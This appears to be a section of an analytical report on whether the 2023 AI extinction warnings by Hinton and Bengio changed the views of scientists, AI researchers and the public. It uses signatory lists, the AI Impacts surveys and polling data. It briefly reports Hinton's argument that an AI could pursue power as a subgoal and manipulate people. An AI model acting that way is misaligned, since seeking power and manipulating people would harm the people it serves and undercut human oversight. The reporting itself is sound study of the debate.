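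The physicist John Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton, signed the pause letter in March 2023, according to the names reposted in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). Hinton had not yet spoken out, so Hopfield could not have been following him, although he may have noticed Bengio's name. After the Nobel announcement, Hopfield told an audience at Princeton that recent advances unnerved him because, as a physicist, he disliked a technology he did not understand well enough to know its limits. That reason is more about missing knowledge than about any person or product, so it comes closest to the argument explanation. Hopfield is not a typical physicist, though, because he invented an early kind of neural network.

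Other scientists who study minds and brains have doubted the danger for reasons from their own fields. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which humans acquired through evolution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case with LeCun in *Scientific American* in 2019. Both pieces appeared before the warnings of 2023. Hinton's subgoal argument is a reply to their reasoning, but a psychologist who found it weak would have a substantive reason to stay unconvinced, even if she admired Hinton.

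An outside scientist who went to the library in 2023 would have found several careful books in favour of worrying about AI and little of the same weight against it. Most of the critics wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and comments on social media, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports "hardly any scholarly publications" that developed their position rigorously. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and one of the best-known critics, questioned at a conference in June 2023 whether the worry deserved serious attention. A scientist who became worried after reading this literature might have been persuaded more by its imbalance than by the strength of the argument.

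### Who signed the Statement on AI Risk

Signatures cover many more people than interviews do but reveal much less about each one. The Center for AI Safety listed 376 names on 31 May 2023, the day after it published the Statement. It labelled 161 "AI Scientists" and 214 "Other Notable Figures", and left one without a label. The second label covers Sam Altman and several other employees of AI companies, as well as lawyers, economists, philanthropists and the musician Grimes, so it does not mean that a person came from outside computing.

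At least 44 of the 376, or about 12 percent, held posts in the natural sciences, medicine, psychology or mathematics, going by the titles beside their names. Another 20 or so were philosophers.

| Field, by title on the list | Signatories | Two of them |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 17 | Martin Rees, Priyamvada Natarajan |
| Life sciences and medicine | 12 | Kevin Esvelt, Stephen Luby |
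| Psychology and cognitive science | 6 | Helena Matute, Michal Kosinski |
| Mathematics and statistics | 5 | Jacob Tsimerman, Olle Häggström |
| Other natural sciences | 4 | Alan Robock, Ju Li |
| Philosophy | 20 | David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett |

These counts are minimums, because many professors gave a university but no field. The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb, for example, is listed as a "Professor of Science". Even so, the numbers are smaller than the publicity implied. The Center for AI Safety's press release described a "historic coalition" of AI experts with physicists, pandemic scientists, nuclear scientists and climate scientists, among others. Only one professor on the list, Robock at Rutgers University, has a title that mentions climate science.

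The order of the names hints at how the organisers found the signatories. Sixteen of the seventeen physicists and astronomers appear in a run of 22 names, and the other six are researchers from AI companies. Most of the philosophers and psychologists are also listed close together. Perhaps the organisers wrote to one discipline at a time, or sorted the page afterwards. On a longer, later version of the Center for AI Safety's list, five of eleven consecutive names belong to people at Duke University, which suggests that colleagues may have recruited one another. A scientist who signed because a colleague asked would have been deferring to that colleague, if to anyone, rather than to Hinton.

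Nearly all the first signatories decided to sign before the public had seen the Statement. Roose reported more than 350 names on the day of publication, so at most about 26 of the 376 can have joined in the following day. The early list therefore shows who accepted an invitation, and nobody has published how many people declined. Millions of scientists work outside AI. If the organisers approached 60 of them to get the 44 on the list, concern was common among those they asked, but if they approached 5,000, it was rare. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so these names are more trustworthy than those on the pause letter, which anybody could sign.

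Some of the best-known outside scientists and philosophers on the list had worried for years. Rees, a former Astronomer Royal, and the philosopher Huw Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Sweden, published *Here Be Dragons*, a book on the dangers of emerging technologies including AI, in 2016. Chalmers, another philosopher, published a long paper on machines surpassing human intelligence in 2010. Hinton did not convert any of these people, but they are also the easiest to identify, because they wrote books or set up institutes. If a physicist on the list had published nothing on the subject, a reader cannot tell whether they had worried for years or Hinton had frightened them in May.

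A signature fits all four explanations, and it doesn't show how worried the signer was. A person who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could still agree that reducing it should be a priority.

### The *Science* paper and the Nobel laureates

Co-authoring a paper is a bigger commitment for an outside scientist than signing an open letter, because a co-author takes responsibility for the whole argument. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in *Science* in May 2024, with Bengio and Hinton as its first two authors. Most of its 25 authors are AI researchers, several others specialise in law or public policy, and one, Yuval Noah Harari, is a historian. The only one who clearly counts as an outside scientist is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on human judgement and who died two months before the paper came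 out.

Kahneman probably did not need Hinton's warning to take AI seriously, because he had told the *Guardian* in 2021 that AI was clearly going to win against human intelligence. But he was talking about its superiority and how people would adjust, not about extinction, so Hinton and Bengio could still have influenced him on that point. The other authors had largely spoken out already. Twelve of the 25 appear on the Center for AI Safety's list of 31 May 2023, and at least two more joined it later. The paper gives their reasons at greater length but is little evidence that concern had spread to other sciences.

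Laureates from other fields became more visible in 2025. That September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. The Nobel laureates Jennifer Doudna, a chemist, and Giorgio Parisi, a physicist, were among its signers. A month later, Hinton and Bengio signed another statement, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

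Sixteen laureates signed a statement in July 2026, but it concerned the economy. Its organisers, among them the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, warned of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. The text mentions large-scale job losses as one risk and higher living standards as a possible benefit, and it describes AI's effects only with "may" or "could".

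Acemoglu's name attracted notice because he was known as an AI sceptic, as Seoul Shinmun's *노벨상 수상자 등 200명 “AI 충격 대비 서둘러야”* (2026) pointed out. He said he wanted to redirect AI so that it works "for the benefit of workers and society". That is a reason for labour and innovation policy, and someone could hold it while thinking extinction-level risk absurd. Brynjolfsson and Korinek, by contrast, had both signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, so some people have signed statements about both worries. A missing name doesn't prove indifference either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, did not sign, though The Decoder quotes him comparing the arrival of human-level AI to ten industrial revolutions at ten times the speed.

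Another group of laureates met at the Vatican that same month to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War organised the meeting, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026). The participants warned that combining the two technologies was eroding human control over existential decisions, and they urged world leaders to halt both arms races, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026). Their concern is closer to extinction-level risk than the economists' is, but the danger they described could arise without a machine that outsmarts everyone, if generals trusted a mediocre system too much. Laureates have campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1950s, so they may be extending an old worry to a new technology.

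Nobody on the May 2023 list seems to have held a Nobel Prize at the time, but by 2026 dozens of laureates were signing. Part of the increase came from people who were already worried and then won the prize. Hinton and Hassabis had signed the Statement, and Hopfield had signed the pause letter, before all three won Nobel Prizes in 2024. That part of the increase is not evidence that Hinton's prize in October 2024 persuaded other laureates.

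The rest of the increase is hard to attribute, because signatories of the later documents were endorsing different things. Doudna may have been willing to support red lines in 2025 but not to sign a statement mentioning extinction in 2023, or the 2023 organisers may never have asked her. AI systems also improved a great deal between those years. Hinton's Nobel Prize may have helped organisers get replies from other laureates, but no laureate quoted here cited Hinton or his award as a reason for signing.

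### How the press presented the warnings

Scientists in other fields mostly learned of the warnings from the news, where reporters decided how much to write about Hinton's life and how much about his reasons. The *New York Times* headline on his departure from Google called him "the Godfather of A.I.". Extracts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) show that the article opens with his half-century of work on the technology, his 2012 breakthrough and his partial regret. The article also mentions that Hinton used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the atomic bomb, when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous. It presents the possible risk to humanity as the view of "tech's biggest worriers".

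The Associated Press also called Hinton the "so-called Godfather of A.I." in its report of 3 May. O'Brien gave most of the report's 21 paragraphs to other people. Only one contains Hinton's explanation of how a machine could get its way, which was that it would have learned manipulation from books, and none explains why it would want to. Five present objections from Margaret Mitchell and Aidan Gomez or describe worries about hype. A biologist who read the report would have learned that a distinguished man was frightened and that some other specialists thought he was wrong, but she would have had very little basis for deciding who was right.

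Some news coverage reported Hinton's argument as well as his credentials. In October 2023 the Canadian Press again used "so-called godfather" and mentioned the Turing Award, but it spent six of 29 short paragraphs on how an AI's subgoals could lead it to seek control. CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* quotes him saying that "if you want to get anything done, get more power", a claim readers could test against their own experience. The report also included a rebuttal from Gomez, who called existential fear a distraction from data protection, bias and misinformation. Hinton said he was "quite optimistic that people are listening", but he did not say whether they were listening to his reasons.

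Long magazine articles had room for both Hinton's life and his reasons. Rothman's 10,000-word profile in the *New Yorker* explained how neural networks learn as well as how Hinton lives. Before interviewing him, Rothman worked through a deep learning textbook and took an online course in linear algebra, according to Scanlan in Nieman Storyboard. But the profile came out in November 2023, six months after the warnings had made headlines, so it could not have contributed to any rise in concern that spring.

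Headlines about the Statement on AI Risk emphasised scientists less than the organisers did. The Center for AI Safety titled its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn". DW, Germany's international broadcaster, attributed the warning to executives in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and Roose's headline in the *New York Times* credited "Industry Leaders". Readers who trusted scientists but suspected companies of hype might have discounted the Statement because of those headlines, even though Hinton and Bengio were the first two names on it.

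*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared a large sample of news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. It used FrameNet, a database that links words to the kinds of situation they describe. "Risk" and "harm", for instance, can both indicate a risky situation. Language about warnings took up a much larger share of the coverage after the release, and language about danger also grew by more than chance would explain. The researchers noticed that journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying what might go wrong or for whom. Such coverage can spread alarm and the names of alarmed people, but it conveys arguments poorly because it leaves out the reasoning. Because the study divides the news at ChatGPT's release, it cannot separate the effect of Hinton's warning from the effect of the chatbot.

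Existential risk was a minor theme in the coverage analysed in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). In the North American part of the sample, existential risks had a prevalence of 6.7 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for societal risks and 32.9 percent for legal and rights-related risks. Europe and the Middle East gave existential risk the most emphasis of any region, but its prevalence in Europe was still only 9.0 percent. A scientist outside AI who followed it in the general news would have read far more about its effects on society and people's rights than about extinction. If she remembered the extinction warnings best, one possible reason is that the people who gave them were famous, and another is that they said so much was at stake.

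## Surveys of researchers before and after the warnings

Signatures and interviews come from people who chose to speak up. Surveys also reach people who would have kept their views to themselves, and two surveys with the same questions, one before May 2023 and one after, can show whether opinion changed. They are much worse at showing why, because the difference between them mixes several things:

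observed change = effect of the warnings + effect of other events + change in who answered + chance

Besides the warnings, events between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the first steps towards AI regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. A control group, such as scientists who had used the new systems but never heard about Hinton's warning, would help separate the effects of the warnings from those of other events. There cannot have been many such scientists by the autumn of 2023.

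If surveys find the same level of concern before and after the warnings, separating the warnings' effect from that of other events is less of a problem. Together they had little net effect, unless something else was reassuring researchers at the same time.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers before and after the warnings. Its 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, ending four months before ChatGPT came out. Its 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, a little over four months after the Statement on AI Risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 738 respondents for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All of them had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, so they were AI researchers rather than scientists outside the field.

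AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so some of the sample sizes below are small. The figures for the three questions about extinction come from an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| What respondents gave a probability for | 2022: number, median, mean | 2023: number, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% |
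| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that outcome | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing that outcome "within the next 100 years" | – | 655; 5%; 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction, from machines that outperform people at every task | 559; 5%; 14% | 2,704; 5%; 9% |

None of the medians changed. The mean answer to the general question (top row) rose by half a percentage point, but the 2022 figure rests on only 149 people. Their answers had a standard deviation of 22.1 points, so the standard error of the 2022 mean is 22.1/√149, or about 1.8 points. The standard error is about 0.6 for the 2023 mean and about 1.9 for the difference between the two. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 4. The mean would rise by 4 points if one AI researcher in five had added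 20 points to their estimate after hearing Hinton and the rest had not changed theirs. The survey therefore rules out a large increase in worry across the field, but a sizeable minority could have become much more worried.

The question in the bottom row went to nearly everyone, so it gives the most precise comparison. The share of respondents who put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent, a drop too large to be due to chance. Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and on average they gave slightly less to both extremes in 2023. The drop therefore does not quite mean that researchers felt reassured.

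The sample also changed. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted only people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. To check whether this affected the results, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58 percent of the total, and found that their opinions closely matched those of the full sample.

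The median can also stay steady while many researchers change their minds. The survey did not follow the same individuals from one year to the next, so some may have become more worried while as many others became less worried. The answers varied widely enough to leave room for movement in both directions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 percent.

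### An earlier date and the same risk

AI researchers did change their minds about timing. AI Impacts asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved 13 years in little more than a year, whereas it had moved only one year over the previous six. Forecasts for a similar question about automating every occupation were much later, but they also moved, from 2164 to 2116.

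It may seem odd that researchers expected such machines so much sooner without thinking them more dangerous. But the general question has no deadline. The probability of an eventual catastrophe is roughly

P(such machines ever arrive) × P(catastrophe if they arrive)

and moving the arrival date from 2060 to 2047 does not by itself change either term. It should raise the second term for anyone who thinks that people need those 13 years to learn how to make the machines safe. Either few respondents thought so, or few made the connection while filling in a questionnaire.

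The capability explanation only partly fits this group. The date moved about as one would expect among people who had spent the year watching ChatGPT and GPT-4, but their estimates of extinction-level risk did not move with it. They may still have felt more alarmed. Bengio had accepted the argument for danger in 2019 but changed course only when the danger seemed close. An AI researcher who went through the same thing would have given the same probability in both surveys despite being far more worried in the second, so asking how likely the danger is is a poor way to detect that kind of change.

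Hinton and Bengio's endorsement could have had some influence on the overall date, since both had drastically shortened their own forecasts by then. AI Impacts also asked in both years about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. Those forecasts moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. The overall date shifted much more, which might mean that researchers had absorbed a general mood rather than studied what the new systems could do. But they already expected most of the tasks within about a decade, so those dates had little room to move earlier. The endorsement explanation fits the extinction estimates poorly, because the typical estimate was unchanged five months after Hinton's warning.

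If the arguments of 2023 had won over many AI researchers, their estimates should have risen too. AI Impacts gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and asked how important the problem was. In 2023, 54 percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. The answers were similar in 2022, and in both years respondents took the problem more seriously than respondents in 2016 had. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022, and then to only 70 percent in 2023, so most of this change happened before Hinton's warnings. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. This is what we would expect if the arguments persuaded them, but people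 who already consider a risk large also have more reason to think about it.

The permission explanation fits these researchers best, because public declarations rose sharply after eminent people spoke, while anonymous answers hardly changed. In the summer of 2022, almost half the respondents privately put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Within a year, hundreds of people in AI had signed a public statement about extinction. This doesn't prove the explanation, because a researcher who signed in 2023 may have said nothing earlier only because nobody had asked.

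### The increase by the end of 2024

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10 percent for the general question, twice the earlier figure. The table lists the results alongside those of the three earlier surveys. The two dates are the dates by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance.

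| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question on extinction or disempowerment, median | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| General question, mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Share wanting a higher priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

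A small shift in answers was enough to double the median from 5 to 10 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5 percent until half of them say 10 or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, about 46.5 percent of respondents who got one of the three versions of the extinction question gave an answer of at least 10 percent. In 2024, 51 percent did, an increase of about 4.5 percentage points.

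Even that rise could have happened without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts got answers from 17 percent of the people it contacted in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and about 10 percent in 2024. If the true share of researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more had stayed at 46.5 percent, but those researchers had become a fifth more likely than their colleagues to reply, the survey would have shown 51 percent. According to Portfolio, the organisers also think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

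If the increase is real, its timing fits poorly with deference to Hinton and Bengio, which should have shown up in October 2023, when their warnings were fresh, rather than a year later. The increase may instead reflect the more capable systems released between the surveys, or arguments that took time to spread through the field. Hinton's Nobel Prize may also have contributed, since fieldwork for the later survey began less than two months after the announcement, but surveys fourteen months apart cannot isolate its effect.

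When respondents were asked in 2024 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a slower pace and 34 percent a faster one. The share who wanted much slower progress grew from 5 to 9 percent.

### How the question changes the answer

A team at University College London got a result that looks completely different. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, it surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers, and it published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in spring 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from researchers in more than 90 countries. The team asked them to write, in their own words, what worried them most about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk.

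The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, published the full list of categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* she puts existential risk at 3.4 percent, but this category overlaps with alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). The four add up to 10.4 percent, which is an upper limit because one answer could count in up to three categories and a worry about control isn't necessarily about extinction.

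The low figure comes largely from asking for a single worry. When the same survey let respondents choose as many possible harms as they liked from a list, 77 percent picked misinformation and fake news (Tech Brew, 2025), though only 8.8 percent wrote down misinformation as their main worry. Likewise, only 3 percent named existential risk, but the others don't necessarily dismiss it. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

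Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys rank dangers similarly. In 2024, 83 percent thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. For two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals, 46 and 43 percent thought so.

Question wording also strongly affects the answers in the AI Impacts surveys. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median of 10 percent, while those asked about extinction from AI in general gave 5 percent, even though the general risk includes loss of control and so cannot be smaller. That gap is as large as the change in the median between October 2023 and December 2024. Grace and colleagues mention a larger effect found by another research group, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending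 on how the question was put. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of other very unlikely events.

Critics think AI Impacts' questions inflate the numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. Her team kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on the subject, paid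 respondents, and found no sign of a response bias large enough to matter much.

The critics have a good case against quoting 5 or 10 percent as the field's considered opinion, but a weaker one against comparing the years. If a question inflates answers by the same amount each time, subtracting the 2022 figure from the 2023 figure removes the inflation. The comparison would be skewed if people like Dietterich became more likely to refuse to answer once the subject was famous, but their absence would raise the average, and the average barely rose.

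Karanam suggests that the language of existential risk has spread from Silicon Valley into the mainstream, partly on the grounds that academics and people in industry mentioned it about equally often in the London team's survey. That is possible, but the team ran the survey only once, in 2024, so it cannot show that fewer people would have mentioned existential risk in 2022.

### From AI researchers to outside scientists

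To show whether scientists outside AI became more worried about it, surveys would have to put the same question to similar physicists, biologists or chemists before and after May 2023. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed eight surveys of AI risk that month, all of AI experts or of people working on AI safety and governance. Without surveys of other scientists, one cannot say whether their concern rose in 2023, or how much of any rise came from trust in Hinton and Bengio. They may have been worried already, as Martin Rees was, or few may ever have become worried.

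There is a little evidence about what scientists outside AI thought before the warnings. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in which specialists on nuclear and biological risks gave a median 2 percent chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. At least some scientists outside AI therefore already took the risk about as seriously as AI experts did. But people who study pandemics and nuclear war are unusually accustomed to thinking about the end of civilisation, and they may have heard the arguments about AI from other participants, since the tournament involved persuasion as well as forecasting.

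The London survey also reached some people from other fields, because scientists and engineers who only apply AI write papers about it too. About 5 percent of respondents said that AI was only slightly part of their job, and another 32 people said it was no part of it. These people, over 200 in total, probably resemble outside scientists more than the rest of the sample does, but they all answered in the summer of 2024, so their replies cannot show a change either.

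AI researchers may be a poor stand-in for other scientists. They have the least need to defer to others about AI, so their estimates could have stayed the same even if Hinton had worried many scientists in other fields.

The objection is sound for the capabilities of AI systems but weaker on whether those systems would be dangerous. Only 10.3 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, so most AI researchers also had some reason to defer to two eminent colleagues who had. Respondents' estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome varied little with seniority, although doctoral students might have been expected to defer more than professors of Hinton's generation. The lack of any clear rise is therefore only weak evidence against very strong deference outside AI.

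AI researchers also differ from outsiders in how they view alarm about AI. AI Impacts asked them how far people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In 2023, after Hinton and Bengio, two founders of the field, had voiced those concerns, 55 percent still did. Researchers who think this have a reason to discount warnings about AI, and scientists in other fields may not share that opinion.

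If a scientist outside AI had asked a colleague in computer science about Hinton that autumn, the odds were slightly better than even that the colleague would have blamed much of the public's worry on misunderstanding. Today she might ask a chatbot and get a very different impression. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. The middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, with a median of 10 percent. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including expert polls. A scientist who wants to defer to the experts would get a single number from a model, although the experts' own estimates range from zero to more than 70 percent.

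## Public polling before and after the warnings

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI and human extinction since 2022, some using the same wording each time. Their results help show whether the public became more concerned after Hinton and Bengio spoke out. Most scientists outside AI learned of the warnings from the same news reports as everyone else, so a large public reaction would make a reaction among scientists more likely.

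### Naming AI without a prompt

*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) shows the steepest rise. It was published by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival. The organisation asks American adults on the survey website Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question doesn't mention AI. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but anyone who writes only "technology" does not.

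| Survey | Share naming AI | Change, in points | 95% margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7 |

The samples are small, about 300 people each time and 350 in April 2023, so the share would vary a little even if opinion stayed the same. For two surveys with shares p₁ and p₂ and sample sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95 percent margin on the difference is

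1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Between April 2023 and April 2024, the period in which Hinton left Google and the Statement on AI Risk came out, the share naming AI rose by only 3 points, from 12% to 15%. The 95% margin of error for that change is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/350 + 0.15 × 0.85/300), or about 5 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8. The other three increases all exceed their margins of error, the first only barely.

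The first increase came too early for the main warnings to have caused it. In its report on the April 2023 survey, the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that media coverage of ChatGPT may explain the increase, and at least 80 percent of respondents had heard of the chatbot. The share grew by 78 percent, from 6.9 to 12.3 percent. The report gives the growth as 178 percent, which is the second figure as a percentage of the first.

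Hinton was still at Google when the survey took place, but he had already told a television interviewer that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. The researchers used a Fox News article about that remark in a test of how news items affect readers. By then, Bengio had signed the pause letter. These early statements may have contributed to the 5-point rise, but they had received far less publicity than ChatGPT and had far less time to affect opinion.

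The share naming AI grew fastest in the four months after ChatGPT came out and again in 2026, by more than a point a month in both periods. In the year of the warnings it rose by about a quarter of a point a month. This fits the capability explanation better than the endorsement explanation. However, there could have been a sharp jump in June 2023 that faded by the following April, which these figures would not show.

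The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that faster AI progress and a "rogue AI summer", with heavy media attention, may have caused the latest increase. It also warns that some respondents don't take the questions seriously, and it does not consider the 34 percent very meaningful on its own. The change over time is more informative, provided that the people on Prolific have not become more interested in AI than other Americans. Respondents can also name AI without worrying about it, for example if they list it third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, and think all three extremely unlikely.

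### Direct questions about extinction

The polling company YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked this on 3 April 2023, in a poll of 20,810 American adults (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). The table shows the share who said they were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
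|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern did not rise after the warnings. When YouGov repeated the question to 1,989 people in November 2023, the share had fallen by 3 points. The margin of error on that change, allowing for YouGov's weighting, is also about 3 points, so concern probably stayed the same or fell slightly.

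The question's position in a poll may affect the answers. In early April 2023 YouGov asked it last of three, according to its article on a second poll that month. The second poll also covered other ways humanity might end, and it again found 46 percent concerned about AI. The early April figure was therefore probably not a chance result, but it came too late to be a clean baseline because GPT-4 and the pause letter had come out in March.

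Concern was lowest, at 36 percent, in the poll that began on 27 November 2024, seven weeks after Hinton's Nobel Prize was announced, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. The prize might have limited the fall in concern, but it clearly did not cause widespread public alarm. Most of the recovery came between March and June 2025, and by the spring of 2026 the figure was almost exactly back to its starting level, according to YouGov (2026).

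The two series can both be right. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of people who named AI unprompted doubled, while the share who said they were concerned when asked directly hardly changed. Many people apparently called the prospect concerning when a pollster mentioned it, but few thought of it themselves. Three years of news could have made people more likely to think of it without making them more afraid of it.

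YouGov's word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a research group that ran its own poll in mid-April 2023, noted that respondents might be saying how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. Its poll instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72 percent said they worried only a little or not at all.

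Rethink Priorities asked the same question again on 2 and 3 June 2023, about seven weeks after the first poll. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test, because the news of Hinton's departure and the Statement both came between the two polls. GPT-4 was already out by the first poll. In June, 68 percent worried only a little or not at all, down 4 points from April. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, with ties counted as half and 50 percent meaning no difference. The researchers could not rule out that the difference was negligible.

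So the warnings may have made Americans slightly more worried about AI, but there was no general alarm. However, the question was about all of AI's negative effects, so growing fear of extinction could have replaced other worries without changing the total. And the second poll began only three days after the Statement came out, which left little time for the news to affect people's opinions.

In Britain the change looks much larger. Respondents there choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5 percent in 2016 to 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in about early June 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). No other cause on the list was chosen by a larger share after February 2022. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in that period. The 5-point gap between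 the American figure of 12 percent in April and the British 17 percent in June should not be credited to Hinton and the Statement, because choosing AI from a list is easier than thinking of it, and the two countries may differ anyway.

Britons were also no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetimes. They seem to have changed which danger they named without coming to think they were in more danger overall. Nuclear war remained far ahead at 55 percent.

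### The polls of autumn 2026

The most recent American figures are higher. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov's 45 percent in April was for the narrower concern that AI would end the human race, so the difference between the two polls does not show that concern rose.

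A mid-September poll for Politico asked 2,064 adults to grade the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent said it almost certainly would, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The majority in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) combines these three groups, the largest of which saw a moderate risk.

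General pessimism about AI did not grow much in 2026, so it can't easily explain why more people now name AI as a cause of extinction. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed mostly the same people in February and March and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. The second round ended in mid-July, so it missed most of the summer.

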